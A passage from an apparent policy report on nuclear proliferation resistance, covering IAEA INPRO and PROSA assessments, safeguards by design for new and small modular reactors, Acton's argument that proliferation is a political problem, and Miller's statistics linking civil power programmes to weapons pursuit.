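| 5. Optimisation | Designers optimise the combination during design and engineering, alongside their other aims, so that it is effective and efficient, works for the operator and is acceptable to the state. | Every design phase; the operator's burden; the state's approval |

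### A fast reactor with its own reprocessing plant

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons plans to build a fast reactor that runs on metal fuel, and next to it a plant that reprocesses the spent fuel and makes new fuel from the plutonium. Scherer and colleagues chose fast reactors for their paper because the material and technology that come with them are more attractive to a state seeking weapons than those of an ordinary power station.

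The assessor begins with the government's commitments. The country needs a safeguards agreement in force and must tell the IAEA that it is pursuing a fast reactor. PROSA's checklist also covers export controls, the national system for accounting for nuclear material, and the additional protocol. Lacking the protocol is a significant gap, because the IAEA cannot then conclude that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities. The government can close this gap by bringing the protocol into force, but a reactor designer cannot. The checklist also includes shared ownership, which the government could arrange by owning the reprocessing plant jointly with other countries.

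This system looks worst on the second requirement, low attractiveness. Scherer and colleagues name reprocessing, enrichment and the making of metal fuel as highly attractive technologies, and the planned site would have two of the three. The assessor also rates the nuclear material on a five-step scale from very low to very high, according to its type, its form and the number of significant quantities. Metal gets the highest rating for form, oxide the next highest, and spent fuel a low one. For quantity, 100 or more significant quantities rate as high, and 1,000 or more as very high. Cochran's pilot-scale plant would separate 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is 100 significant quantities and therefore rates as high.

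A designer could improve these ratings somewhat. Switching from metal to oxide fuel would lower the rating for form by one step, and keeping less than 800 kilograms of plutonium on the site would do the same for the quantity rating. But neither change would make the system unattractive, since the site would still have a plant for separating plutonium.

INPRO does not fail the system for this, because although attractiveness should be low, the acceptance limit is only that the attractiveness of all the technology and material "is addressed". Scherer, Ardhammar and colleagues (2023), in *Updating and Enhancing the INPRO Proliferation Resistance Methodology for Better Sustainability Assessments*, explain that they expect a state to add more barriers where the material is more attractive, rather than to have no attractive material. The assessor should also establish whether the planners considered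 alternatives, why they chose the more attractive option, and how they will deal with the consequences. The gap here would therefore be a missing justification or plan, which the designer could supply without giving up reprocessing.

The country then has to show that inspectors can cope with the bulk plutonium in the reprocessing plant and the liquid-metal coolant in the reactor. For a new type of plant, the IAEA may have no inspection approach and no certified instruments, which is a gap under PROSA. The designer can help through safeguards by design, for instance by reserving space for measuring stations before construction. If no suitable instrument exists, somebody still has to develop one and get it certified.

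For the fourth requirement, the assessor traces the technically plausible ways the state could divert material or misuse the plants. One is Pilat's route of hiding uranium targets in the blanket. If occasional inspections were the only barrier to this, the system would have a gap. The designer could leave no room for targets in or near the core. They could also give the core so little spare reactivity (capacity to sustain the chain reaction beyond what normal running needs) that it would not run with undeclared targets absorbing neutrons. Inspectors could watch the fuel as it goes in and out. These barriers work in different ways, so a trick that defeats one would not necessarily defeat the others.

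However, adding barriers is not enough to satisfy the requirement. An earlier IAEA study, PRADA, examined ways of diverting material from the DUPIC recycling process. It concluded that robustness depends on whether the IAEA can meet its safeguards goals with all the barriers in place, and with how much confidence, rather than on the number of barriers or their individual strength.

The last requirement is that the designer consider how these measures burden the operator. For example, a core with little spare reactivity might need refuelling more often, which would interrupt the electricity supply and give inspectors more fuel movements to follow. Such conflicts are much easier to resolve during design than after construction. A company that fixed its design before considering proliferation would not have met this requirement, and might have to revise the design to do so. The state also has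 to approve the result.

A country could in principle close all these gaps and still own a plant that separates plutonium. Scherer and colleagues accept this, writing that better reactors and fuel forms can improve proliferation resistance but do not reduce the risks of the separated material itself. They call for stronger safeguards, tighter material security and diplomacy, and raise the possibility of multinational fuel-cycle centres under strict control.

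### What PROSA removed and the revision kept

INPRO published its method in 2003, revised it after 14 case studies, and issued a nine-volume manual in 2008. The volume on proliferation resistance contained the current basic principle in slightly different words, and five user requirements with 17 criteria. Several people who tried to apply it, including the PRADA team, wanted clearer acceptance limits and better-organised evaluation tables.

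PROSA began in 2012, led by the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, with eleven countries and the European Commission taking part. The team cut the five requirements to three: state commitments, ease of detection and multiple barriers. It moved efficiency from the fifth requirement into the third and dropped the separate requirement on attractiveness. Assessors still had to list the type, quantity and form of the country's nuclear material, but mainly to estimate how much inspection it would need.

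The team also matched the amount of assessment work to the country. A newcomer that buys a single plant identical to one the IAEA already inspects elsewhere might only have to show that its commitments are in order. This is sensible for one standard power reactor, since the IAEA has already worked out how to inspect that design. It would be a poor basis for approving a country that planned to add reprocessing later, and the assessment would have to start again if the plans changed.

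The Korean institute tested the simplified method on the conceptual design of a factory that would make metal fuel for a sodium-cooled fast reactor. The PRADA team had recommended that the next trial cover a complete nuclear energy system in one state, including transport, a reactor and waste disposal. PROSA's trial covered only that factory, so it could not show how well the method handles a state that combines material from one plant with equipment from another.

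The experts who revised the 2008 volume took some of PROSA's advice but kept attractiveness as a requirement and expanded it. They had the stronger argument. PROSA dropped the requirement because no intrinsic barrier is sufficient without adequate safeguards. That is true, but by the same principle safeguards are insufficient without intrinsic barriers, most obviously in a breakout.

In other respects the revised volume is shorter and more cautious. Scherer and colleagues reported in 2023 that it had 11 criteria instead of 17, mostly because the safeguards requirement went from six criteria to two. The revision also added checklists and a worked example on attractiveness. It dropped the phrases "proliferation risk" and "proliferation barriers", and changed "shall" to "should" in the basic principle because the IAEA reserves "shall" for its safety standards. The principle now covers all nuclear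 material instead of only fissile material, and other nuclear explosives as well as weapons.

The revised volume also narrows the subject by replacing the 2008 volume's term *acquisition path analysis* with *diversion path analysis*. The IAEA reserves the first term for its study of a whole state, including possible secret plants. Diversion path analysis starts from declared material and plants.

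The revised manual has been slow to appear. In August 2025 Bojja and Scherer said that a preprint should be ready soon, and the fast-reactor paper lists it as still to be published. The IAEA's web page *Assessment Methodology for Innovative Nuclear Energy Systems (INPRO Methodology)* places it in the publication pipeline, where it has been since at least the start of 2020. The IAEA's *More on INPRO Methodology* still lists the 2008 volume under proliferation resistance, although INPRO has updated its manuals in all the other areas. A government that wants to use the newer requirements has to piece them together from conference papers.

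### When the state assesses itself

INPRO is mainly a tool for self-assessment, so the host state, which is the possible adversary, carries out the assessment and, under the fifth requirement, approves the barriers meant to hinder it. This works well for a government that wants to keep its programme peaceful and cheap to inspect, because its own engineers know the plans and can change them. However, a government that wanted to keep the weapons option open could complete the same assessment and leave out whatever was inconvenient. The PROSA team hoped the process would help countries assure others of their peaceful intentions, but other governments would have to check the answers themselves.

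The method also covers only declared systems, so it does not examine secret plants or illicit purchases. The additional protocol, which INPRO checks for, reduces this problem. Nor does the assessor judge whether the government intends to build a weapon. PROSA distinguishes proliferation resistance, the difficulty of following a path to a weapon, from proliferation risk, which also depends on whether the state wants to follow it. A country can therefore have a system with high resistance and still be a serious risk, or have one with low resistance and pose little risk.

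The aim of an INPRO assessment is to find weaknesses that a designer can fix. It rates individual technologies and materials, but it gives no overall score and does not rank countries or reactors. Bojja and Scherer recommend the revised method for comparing options, but someone who wants to compare designs by how they perform along each pathway would use the Generation IV method.

These limits leave the IAEA open to the criticism that it avoids judging its members' fuel-cycle choices. The acceptance limit for attractiveness supports this criticism, because a country can choose reprocessing, explain why, add safeguards and pass, even if it could have run ordinary reactors on low-enriched uranium and never separated any plutonium. INPRO also depends on extra contributions from its member states, several of which have invested heavily in reprocessing or fast reactors, and it began by assuming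 that nuclear power should expand.

The charge goes too far if it means the agency's staff hide the problem. Scherer and colleagues, several of whom work at the IAEA, say openly that separated plutonium is highly attractive and that design does not remove the danger. The NPT also promises its members the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, so the agency has little authority over which fuel cycle they choose. If INPRO failed every country that reprocessed, those countries would probably stop using it, and their designers would lose a useful list of things to fix.

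But passing an INPRO assessment cannot settle whether a country should have a reprocessing plant. Governments deciding whether to sell it the technology have to judge that separately and consider the country's intentions, which INPRO leaves out.

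## Safeguards by design: plants built to be inspected

Once a country has a plant that separates plutonium, other governments depend on inspectors to tell them where the plutonium goes. Zentner and others who see no technical cure for proliferation therefore want engineers to make inspectors' work easier. Under *safeguards by design*, a company plans for IAEA inspection from its first drawings, just as it plans for maintenance or fire exits. Mayhew's *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2024) quotes the agency's definition, which covers new plants and changes to existing ones and extends through decommissioning.

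The argument for safeguards by design is largely about money. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its regular budget has grown little faster than inflation since the 1980s, as Mayhew points out, while the number of places it must inspect has risen. If an inspector needs scaffolding to reach a seal, the agency and the operator lose time on every visit for the life of the plant.

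Designing plants for inspection helps against secret diversion, but it loses most of its value in a breakout, because the state will probably have switched off the cameras.

### From the first drawings to the finished walls

Suppose a company is designing a building to store a power station's spent fuel in steel casks for several decades. It first needs somebody who understands safeguards. Whitlock suggests looking for this person at national laboratories, consultancies, the national regulator or the IAEA.

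The company can approach the IAEA informally or go through its government's support programme, through which member states give the agency money and expertise. In 2018 the agency opened a task for small reactors within these programmes. The designer and the agency work together on a technical report on what a sound, affordable inspection plan would need. Companies worry about their trade secrets, so the IAEA keeps their drawings on a secure internal network and will destroy its copies afterwards if necessary.

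The team then works out how the host state might remove fuel from the store. It could load a dummy assembly into a cask and keep the real one, reopen a cask years later, or take fuel out through a maintenance door. Mayhew cites a 2012 Idaho National Laboratory list of design aims. The designer should leave as few alternative routes for material as possible and draw clear boundaries around each area in which the operator balances its nuclear material accounts. Inspectors should be able to reach every store and flow of material. They also need *continuity of knowledge*, unbroken evidence from seals, cameras and detectors that material they have already checked is still there and unaltered. If there is a gap in that evidence, they have to check the material again, which is hard once it is inside a thick steel cask.

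These aims affect ordinary decisions about the building. Every opening large enough for fuel needs watching, so the designer removes any the operator can do without and groups the rest where one camera can cover them. The camera needs steady light and power, and a view that a crane or a row of casks will not block. The cask lids need sealing points that an inspector can reach quickly without receiving much radiation. Whitlock gives the example of sealing in a spent-fuel store, where a good arrangement lets inspectors work for years with little disturbance to the operator.

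The building also needs cable routes for the agency's instruments, preferably with room for equipment not yet invented. If the instruments can send their data to the IAEA, inspectors may need to visit less often. The agency may also be able to share the operator's instruments, which saves buying two sets. It must then be able to authenticate the readings, because the operator may be working for the government that the agency is checking.

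Inspectors visit during construction to compare the building with its declared design, a step called *design information verification*. They have to do this while they can still reach the parts, because an undeclared pipe is much harder to find once workers have poured the concrete.

Some of these choices conflict with safety. Staff need enough emergency exits, but every exit is another possible route for removing nuclear material. The SMR Regulators' Forum's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023) recommends including safety, security and safeguards specialists on the design team so that they find such conflicts early.

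Planning an inspection with people who may later be on the side being inspected could weaken it. The SMR Regulators' Forum observes that the adversary in safeguards is the operator and the state, and an adversary who knows the defences can adapt to them. The IAEA keeps some protection against this because the joint technical report is only a starting point. Whitlock says the agency later develops the actual inspection plan at its own discretion and keeps it confidential.

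### What states must declare and what designers may volunteer

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the state is legally required to give the IAEA design information for each nuclear plant. The older rule set the deadline at 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, when most of the building would already be standing. In 1992 the agency's Board of Governors approved a change, known as *modified Code 3.1*, that requires preliminary design information as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises its construction, whichever comes first.

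A state with an additional protocol must also report each year on its general plans for developing its fuel cycle over the next ten years, including research. This requirement can alert the agency to a new type of plant, but it does not oblige anyone to discuss how to inspect the plant.

Even the 1992 rule takes effect late from an engineer's point of view. By the time a government decides to build, the vendor has usually settled the layout, and Whitlock expects that adding seals and cameras then would typically mean changing the design. Safeguards by design covers the years before that decision and is voluntary. The IAEA describes it as a best practice that adds no new requirement and does not replace the state's duty to declare.

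Mayhew found no state on record in 2024 that required its designers to do this as part of licensing or made it a condition of an export licence.

### Monitors fitted late, and a reactor sold with them

In the 1980s the IAEA began to consider wide use of instruments that record what happens in a plant while no inspector is there. It decided that a system was worth installing if the savings on inspection would repay its cost within three years. Many of the plants already existed, and former agency officials quoted by Mayhew recalled that installation was "costly, time consuming, had considerable impact on the operator", and that the compromises it involved made the safeguards less effective.

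Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC (2022), describes similar trouble at reactors. Fitting safeguards equipment late can, in extreme cases, delay a reactor's start-up or a modified plant's return to service. Some seals have ended up in hard-to-reach places, and strict computer security rules have made it difficult to send data out of the plant.

This evidence is clearer about what goes wrong than about how much it costs. Mayhew names no plant and gives no figure for the monitoring systems, and a vendor's finance director would want both. The three-year rule at least suggests that the agency expected large savings where it chose to install the systems, although it may not have counted the operator's losses.

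Canada's CANDU reactor is a clearer example of early planning. The operator of an ordinary light-water reactor shuts it down to change the fuel, and inspectors can look at the fuel then. A CANDU operator changes short bundles of fuel while the reactor is running, and nobody can physically inspect the used bundles until they reach the storage pool. A state could exploit this by moving bundles through the reactor quickly to obtain weapon-grade plutonium.

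From the late 1970s, the IAEA and Canadian researchers developed instruments for this problem. Core-discharge monitors detect used fuel as it leaves the core, and bundle counters count the bundles on their way to the pool. If more bundles leave the core than reach the pool, or if they leave much faster than the reactor's electricity output would explain, inspectors have reason to ask why. According to Whitlock, CANDU's designers made the instruments part of the standard design, so later customers did not have to fit them into a finished building.

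Operators value refuelling at power, but it gives inspectors no pause in which to look. The instruments reduced this weakness in the design without requiring the reactor to shut down for refuelling.

Rokkasho was a larger undertaking, the first commercial-scale reprocessing plant in a country without nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s, the IAEA, the operator and the Japanese authorities developed its safeguards alongside the plant, drawing on earlier experience. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) traces Rokkasho's lessons through a history of safeguards that began at the West Valley reprocessing plant in the United States.

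Early planning could not eliminate the measurement error that Cochran described at large reprocessing plants. A government that finds the remaining uncertainty unacceptable has to question whether to have the plant at all.

Both projects also had conditions that are becoming rare. In each, a few organisations worked for years on one design, and everyone involved knew that the IAEA would inspect it.

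### A hundred new designs at once

*Small modular reactors* (SMRs) usually produce up to 300 megawatts of electricity, about a third as much as a large reactor. Manufacturers plan to build them as modules in factories and ship them to the customer. Whitlock counted almost a hundred designs under development in 2024.

In the past the IAEA could wait until a state declared a new reactor to start planning safeguards, because construction often took a decade and the new reactor resembled earlier ones. Many SMRs are unfamiliar and quicker to build. Researchers have discussed or tested many of the underlying design concepts for decades, but few have been under significant international safeguards.

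The table lists some of the difficulties that Whitlock and the SMR Regulators' Forum identify, and ways a designer could reduce them.

| Feature | Difficulty for the inspector | What the designer could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Molten fuel | There are no fuel assemblies to count. Fuel can stick to surfaces or drain into tanks, and some designs process it chemically on site. | Instruments and access wherever fuel can collect, including during maintenance |
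| Pebble fuel | The items are small and easy to conceal, and the operator moves them while the reactor runs. | Unattended monitoring of the flow, and storage containers that inspectors can seal |
| Small fuel elements stacked in a pool | The upper layer hides the lower one from inspectors looking down. | Racks that leave every element visible |
| Heat sold alongside electricity | The electricity output no longer shows how hard the reactor is working. | Monitoring of every form of output |
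| Remote site | Visits are expensive, and a small reactor's heat is hard to see by satellite. | Unattended instruments and a reliable, secure data link |

Inspectors care about a reactor's power because it indicates how much fuel the operator should have used and how much plutonium the reactor should have made. An operator who understated the power could hide some of the fuel use and some of the plutonium. If a reactor heats a town as well as supplying the grid, the IAEA needs figures for the heat too.

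At remote sites, inspectors would like to replace visits with data sent automatically, but a mine or isolated settlement that needs its own reactor may also lack a fast, reliable data connection. Somebody has to pay for one, and the operator may need the same connection to run the reactor from a distance. The regulators want designers to plan for both uses together and to protect the connection against tampering.

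Inspection effort does not shrink in proportion to a reactor's size. A company that installs many small reactors creates many sites to visit, each with its own seals and cameras. The SMR Regulators' Forum therefore warns that the inspection effort per plant must come down. An agency with a nearly flat budget could not inspect every microreactor the way it inspects a large power station.

### Sealed cores hinder both sides

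Many SMR developers plan to ship reactors from the factory with the fuel sealed inside, according to Mayhew. Some would keep the reactor closed for years. As with NERAC's long-life cores, a host state that wanted the plutonium would have to break into the reactor and handle intensely radioactive fuel, perhaps without refuelling equipment.

A sealed reactor vessel also keeps inspectors from the fuel. At a light-water reactor, they can count the fuel assemblies each time the operator opens the vessel for refuelling, but with a sealed core they may not have that opportunity for a decade or more. The SMR Regulators' Forum lists long-life cores among the features that make misuse and the diversion of spent fuel harder to detect.

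Inspectors would have to verify the fuel before the manufacturer closed the vessel and then rely on their own seals and monitors. A failure of those seals or monitors would be more serious than at an ordinary reactor, where inspectors could count the fuel again at the next refuelling. After such a failure, they would have to accept the gap in their evidence, find a way to measure the fuel from outside, or ask the owner to open a reactor not meant to be opened on site.

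A reactor that runs for years without new fuel may need a large reserve of reactivity at the start. According to the SMR Regulators' Forum, uranium targets hidden in a core with such a surplus might not disturb the readings that inspectors follow. A properly sealed vessel makes it hard for the host state to insert targets, but inspectors can rely on this only if they know what was inside when the vessel left the factory and that nobody has opened it since.

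Inspectors can rely on a sealed core as a barrier only if they watched it being sealed. After a breakout, a sealed core hinders the state more than a camera does, because the state still has to open the vessel and reprocess the fuel.

### Who may inspect the factory?

A reactor core is best checked before it is sealed, but that may happen in a country where the IAEA has no right to check it. Several of the states developing small modular reactors (SMRs) have nuclear weapons and so choose which facilities to offer for inspection. If a company in one of these states sells a fuelled reactor to a country without nuclear weapons, the obligation to accept full safeguards applies only in the buyer's country, after the core has been sealed.

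*IAEA Design Information Verification Authorities for Small Modular Reactors*, a 2019 paper from two American national laboratories, points to a second legal gap. Some of the agency's rights depend on nuclear material being present, and a factory that makes the reactor vessel and its internal parts but does not fuel the reactor may contain none. Inspectors might then need a different legal basis for entry or have to accept more limited access, even though the factory is the only place where they could see the inside of the reactor.

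Early design information raises a similar problem. As soon as the importing state authorises construction, it must give the IAEA this information, but the drawings belong to a foreign company that has no such duty. Mayhew asks who should supply them and which forum could settle the matter.

The importing state could solve part of this by writing the IAEA's needs into the purchase contract, such as design information and a chance to verify the core before it is closed. To enter a factory, the IAEA would still need consent from the government of the country where it is located. A vendor competing for the order would have a reason to lobby for that consent.

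### Why vendors wait

Mayhew describes a catch-22 in which the IAEA looks to governments and industry to practise safeguards by design, governments look to industry, and industry looks to the IAEA.

The IAEA hesitates to approach designers because it lacks the staff to contact them all, and if it approached only a few, it could seem to favour them over their competitors. National support programmes hesitate for the same reason. Some companies contact the IAEA themselves, hoping for a "stamp of approval" to show customers, which the agency cannot give. Mayhew says, without giving a count, that most developers of advanced reactors are either unaware of safeguards requirements or not considering them.

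Whitlock, writing from inside the agency in the same year, was more hopeful. He reported that awareness had risen significantly over the previous five years, and nine national programmes had accepted the task on small reactors. But he conceded that progress was slower than the agency had expected, because companies could easily put off voluntary work when something more urgent came up. Both accounts can be true if the companies already talking to the IAEA are still a minority.

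Awareness alone would not solve the financial problem. The designer pays for the extra engineering and perhaps for research into new instruments, often before it has a customer. The benefits come later and go mostly to others. The operator loses less time to inspections, the IAEA spends less on each visit, and foreign governments get better assurance. The operator is also legally responsible for safeguards at the plant, so a designer may reasonably ask why it should pay.

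A reactor vendor can recover the cost of designing for safeguards if customers will pay more for a reactor that is easier to inspect, or if the work prevents an expensive delay. Whitlock argues that the risk is small because the types of safeguards measures vary little between countries, so work done for one customer should be useful to the next. This argument is persuasive for cable routes and camera positions, but less so for a new instrument that might take years to develop and that the IAEA might decide not to use.

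According to Mayhew, the American reactor company Westinghouse concluded in 2023 that designing safeguards into its eVinci microreactor had a net benefit for the business. It weighed the direct cost, the extra design work and delay, and the uncertainty about when the product would reach the market against the wider market that a safeguards-ready reactor could enter. Westinghouse was judging its own product before commercial sales, so its conclusion shows that one vendor found the argument convincing, not that the investment has paid off.

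Vendors in nuclear-weapon states have the weakest incentive to design for safeguards. Most civil plants in those states operate without IAEA inspection, so an engineer can spend a career in the industry without meeting an inspector, and universities seldom teach safeguards to nuclear engineers. If the first customers are at home, the company can license, build and sell its reactor without any provision for the IAEA. It needs that provision when the first export order arrives, but by then the design is fixed and changes are expensive. Such companies may also be small start-ups whose investors want a working reactor as soon as possible.

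### South Korea's report on SMART100

Comprehensive safeguards already apply in South Korea. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute announced that its SMART100 would be the first small modular reactor to have a safeguards technical report formally submitted to the IAEA. The reactor, a pressurised-water design producing about 110 megawatts of electricity, received South Korea's standard design approval in 2024.

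World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design* leaves it unclear whether the report had already been submitted. The institute said the submission was scheduled for later in the year, but Jae Sung Lee, who manages the task at the IAEA, referred to a report already submitted and said the agency was ready to begin its internal process of finalising it. It is also unclear whether the IAEA has since completed that process. Because these reports are internal agency documents, outsiders may learn little from this one even when it is finished.

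The institute then called SMART100 the first small reactor to gain international recognition for both safety and safeguards. This comes close to claiming an approval that the IAEA says it does not give. A completed report would mean that the designer and the IAEA had worked out what an inspection plan should contain. The IAEA would still write the plan once a customer decided to build.

SMART100 is also among the easier cases because it is a water-cooled reactor with solid fuel and periodic refuelling, similar to the types that inspectors have known for decades. A finished report on a molten-salt reactor or a factory-sealed core would be much stronger evidence that the process can handle difficult designs. By the time of the announcement, ten countries were supporting the task, and their work included molten-salt reactors.

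### What regulators could change

Companies hesitate to do work that their regulator neither requires nor encourages, as Whitlock acknowledges, so regulators may be best placed to end the deadlock. The SMR Regulators' Forum has agreed on non-binding advice that developers should approach the IAEA early and include safeguards staff in the design team. If radiation or other hazards will keep inspectors out of part of a plant, the Forum advises the designer to provide another way to verify what is there.

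Some national regulators already consider safeguards in reviews before a formal licence application, but many do not. Lee told World Nuclear News that licensing processes in many countries increasingly include them. The IAEA wants regulators to require that safeguards be considered at this pre-licensing stage.

The history of safety suggests that firm support from senior managers matters. Between 2005 and 2008, the US Department of Energy reviewed how its projects considered safety during design, and then adopted new standards. When Pacific Northwest National Laboratory looked for lessons in 2010, it found that the pressure to build in safety had been much stronger than any comparable pressure for safeguards. Senior managers were so committed that the effort "could not be permitted to fail", in the laboratory's words, quoted by Mayhew.

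A licensing requirement would treat all vendors alike, removing the worry about favouritism and giving each company a reason to set money aside. The requirement would be hard to write as a technical standard, because the IAEA decides on safeguards case by case and has published only best practices. A regulator could more easily require evidence that the company has analysed the diversion routes, consulted safeguards experts and left room for the equipment they expect to need.

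The IAEA made cooperation with industry a main theme of its safeguards symposium in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026. Madden (2026), an IAEA safeguards evaluator, announced in the article *Viewpoint* a training day for engineers and project managers and an evening for companies to show their technology. At the opening, Massimo Aparo, head of the agency's safeguards department, listed closer work with industry and regulators on design among the gains since the previous symposium in 2022. Xinhua's account of the opening mentions no new obligation on designers.

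WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates' regulator presented an inspection framework at the symposium that covers safety, security and safeguards together. Such a framework could give a vendor one set of expectations to design for instead of three.

Regulators in nuclear-weapon states have less reason to require designs that are ready for inspection, since this would impose a cost on domestic companies for the benefit of inspections abroad. A foreign government buying a plant can still get a vendor to design for inspection, even if the vendor's own regulator doesn't require it, by making this a condition of the order before the design is fixed.

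## The objection that proliferation is a political problem

A vendor can deliver a plant that is hard to misuse and easy to inspect, but the buyer then decides how to run it. In *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* (2009), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that designers gave this too little thought. He started from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in 1968 that some problems have no technical solution. Hardin's example was overpopulation, which people hoped to solve with new strains of wheat, without giving anything up. Acton considered proliferation the same kind of problem because it depends on what a government intends.

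He accepts technology that hinders diversion or makes it easier to detect, but objects to developing and selling such technology without asking what the owner will want, what the law allows and how other governments will react. In that case, proliferation resistance is "at best irrelevant and at worst counterproductive". It is irrelevant if the owner can simply stop using the feature, and counterproductive if the feature helps to sell equipment that a state could misuse.

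### What an owner can undo

Acton's fullest example is DUPIC, the process that turns spent light-water fuel into fuel for CANDU reactors. He grants that a CANDU running on this fuel produces plutonium that is less attractive for weapons than one running on natural uranium. He also grants that a state would find a DUPIC plant harder to turn to military use than an ordinary reprocessing plant, because it grinds up the spent fuel instead of dissolving it.

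Acton worried about who would buy the reactors. Canada was the only commercial supplier of heavy-water reactors, and it hoped that DUPIC would revive interest in them. But a customer who bought a CANDU for recycled fuel could also run it on natural uranium, and Acton thought few buyers would promise not to. The switch would be legal, and the owner could justify it by citing the cost or saying that its DUPIC plant needed repairs. More countries might then own a good source of plutonium than if nobody had developed DUPIC.

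How much harm this would do depends on how many extra reactors DUPIC helped to sell, and in 2009 those sales were only a vendor's hope. Inspectors would still have the CANDU's bundle counters and discharge monitors. Even if both objections hold, the poorer plutonium was DUPIC's main benefit at the reactor, and the owner could give it up with its next fuel order.

Breeder reactors have a similar problem. The plutonium that forms in the uranium blanket is much better for weapons than the plutonium in the *driver*, the fuel that keeps the reactor running. Some engineers therefore planned to reprocess the two together, so that the blanket plutonium would be mixed with the less suitable plutonium from the driver. Acton called such efforts little more than symbolic, because nothing technical, legal or political would stop a state from reprocessing the blanket separately.

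In the version of doped fuel that Acton considered, a manufacturer adds americium-241 to fresh light-water fuel so that the spent fuel contains more plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can set off a weapon too early. Most experts thought the increase would be too small to matter. Even if it were larger, the scheme would work only if every foreign supplier sold only doped fuel and countries with their own fuel factories did not make the ordinary kind. Americium also emits gamma radiation, which makes the fuel awkward to handle, so Acton expected the industry to oppose any such agreement.

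He was less sure about one thorium design, the Radkowsky reactor, which denatures its uranium-233 with natural uranium. The natural uranium also contributes to the reactor's power, so the reactor might not work if its owner left it out.

Research on fast burner reactors can also help countries build breeders. The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership promoted burners partly because they offer few opportunities for misuse. But burners and breeders pose similar engineering problems, so Acton concluded that American money for burners would inevitably help breeder development. The Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that coordinates research on new reactors, had acknowledged in 2002 that all the fast reactors it was considering could contribute equally to burning or breeding. Making a burner hard to convert would not solve this problem, because another country could use the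 research to build a breeder from the start.

### Cheap, costly and visible reversals

Recycled CANDU fuel, joint reprocessing and doped fuel protect against a host state only while the state agrees to use them, and it makes that choice again with every fuel order or reprocessing run. Because states can modify their plants, Pilat (2009), in *Proliferation Resistance*, wanted designers to plan for inspection and inspectors to keep checking the design for as long as the plant runs.

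Some features are harder for owners to undo. The table compares six features by what the owner would have to spend or give up to reverse each one, and whether outsiders would notice.

| Feature | How the owner would undo it | Cost to the owner | Chance that outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled fuel in a CANDU | Order natural-uranium fuel | Little | Good under inspection, but the switch is lawful |
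| Blanket reprocessed with driver fuel | Reprocess the blanket separately | Little | Depends on monitoring inside the plant |
| Doped fuel | Buy or make ordinary fuel | None, and handling gets easier | Good under inspection, but the switch is lawful |
| High burn-up in a light-water reactor | Take the fuel out early | Lost electricity and extra fuel | Fairly good, because the reactor has to shut down |
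| Burner core | Rearrange it as a breeder | Depends on the design | Good if inspectors can follow the fuel |
| Sealed long-life core | Break open the vessel | Probably the use of the reactor | Good while seals and monitors work |

After a breakout, a barrier matters only to the extent that it is hard to reverse, which is why Pilat is interested in limits on plutonium production that are hard to undo. The visibility of a reversal matters earlier, while the state still wants to appear law-abiding.

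But other governments can do little about a reversal they detect if the owner had the right to make it. A country that switches its CANDU reactor from recycled fuel to natural uranium has broken no promise, and its neighbours would have to argue that an ordinary commercial decision was a threat. A sale contract that required recycled fuel would strengthen their position, but somebody would have to negotiate that clause and be willing to enforce it, and Acton doubted that suppliers or buyers wanted such limits.

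### Other people's reasons for wanting enrichment

The US Department of Energy had offered a broader argument for recycling. If power companies reused plutonium, they would need less enriched uranium, and the less profitable market would attract fewer new enrichment plants. Acton replied that the cost of developing centrifuges already kept out anyone interested only in profit. The two companies then entering the business had avoided much of that cost. The French firm Areva bought its centrifuges from the European consortium Urenco, which kept the technology secret from it, and the American firm USEC built on a government programme cancelled in 1985.

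More importantly, the small enrichment programmes that worried other governments were not commercial ventures. Pakistan and Iraq wanted highly enriched uranium for weapons, Iran appeared at least to want the option, and Brazil began by wanting a weapons option and continued largely for prestige. None of the four countries would have given up its programme because the world market had shrunk.

He also expected that other countries would treat American recycling as permission to reprocess but would not copy the American method. A newcomer would naturally choose the older PUREX process, which yields pure plutonium, because it is simple and widely documented. Japan had spent $20 billion on its Rokkasho plant, which uses a slightly modified version of PUREX, and was unlikely to replace it.

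### Civil programmes and weapons since 1954

If intentions matter more than equipment, countries with nuclear power should not turn to weapons much more often than countries without it. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested this in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). His data start in 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and end in 2000. For each country and year, he recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. He took the dates of weapons programmes from Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell, who counts a country as pursuing weapons once it has taken an important step such as a cabinet decision. Miller left out research reactors because many countries that own one have never built a power station.

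| Situation in a given year | Years observed, all countries | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. But when Miller included reactors under construction, countries with a power programme were more than twice as likely to start one. This finding rests on few cases, since 0.51 per cent of 780 is only four. Miller also doubts whether Iran belongs among the countries with a power programme, because it had stopped work on its reactor when it began to pursue weapons during its war with Iraq.

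Rich industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs, which could distort a simple comparison. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models, some of which allowed for industrial capacity and income, and some for political conditions such as rivalries and alliances with nuclear powers. In seven of them, power programmes were associated with lower odds of pursuing weapons, but in none could he distinguish the effect from zero. He concedes that with so few weapons programmes to count, the tests could miss a real effect. In one model, the odds were 40 per cent higher for countries with power programmes, and industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

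The individual histories are easier to interpret. Twenty-eight countries had power programmes and never pursued weapons between 1945 and 2009, among them Japan, Finland and both Germanys. Ten countries pursued weapons while they had a power programme, but five of them had started pursuing weapons first. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before it began pursuing weapons, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

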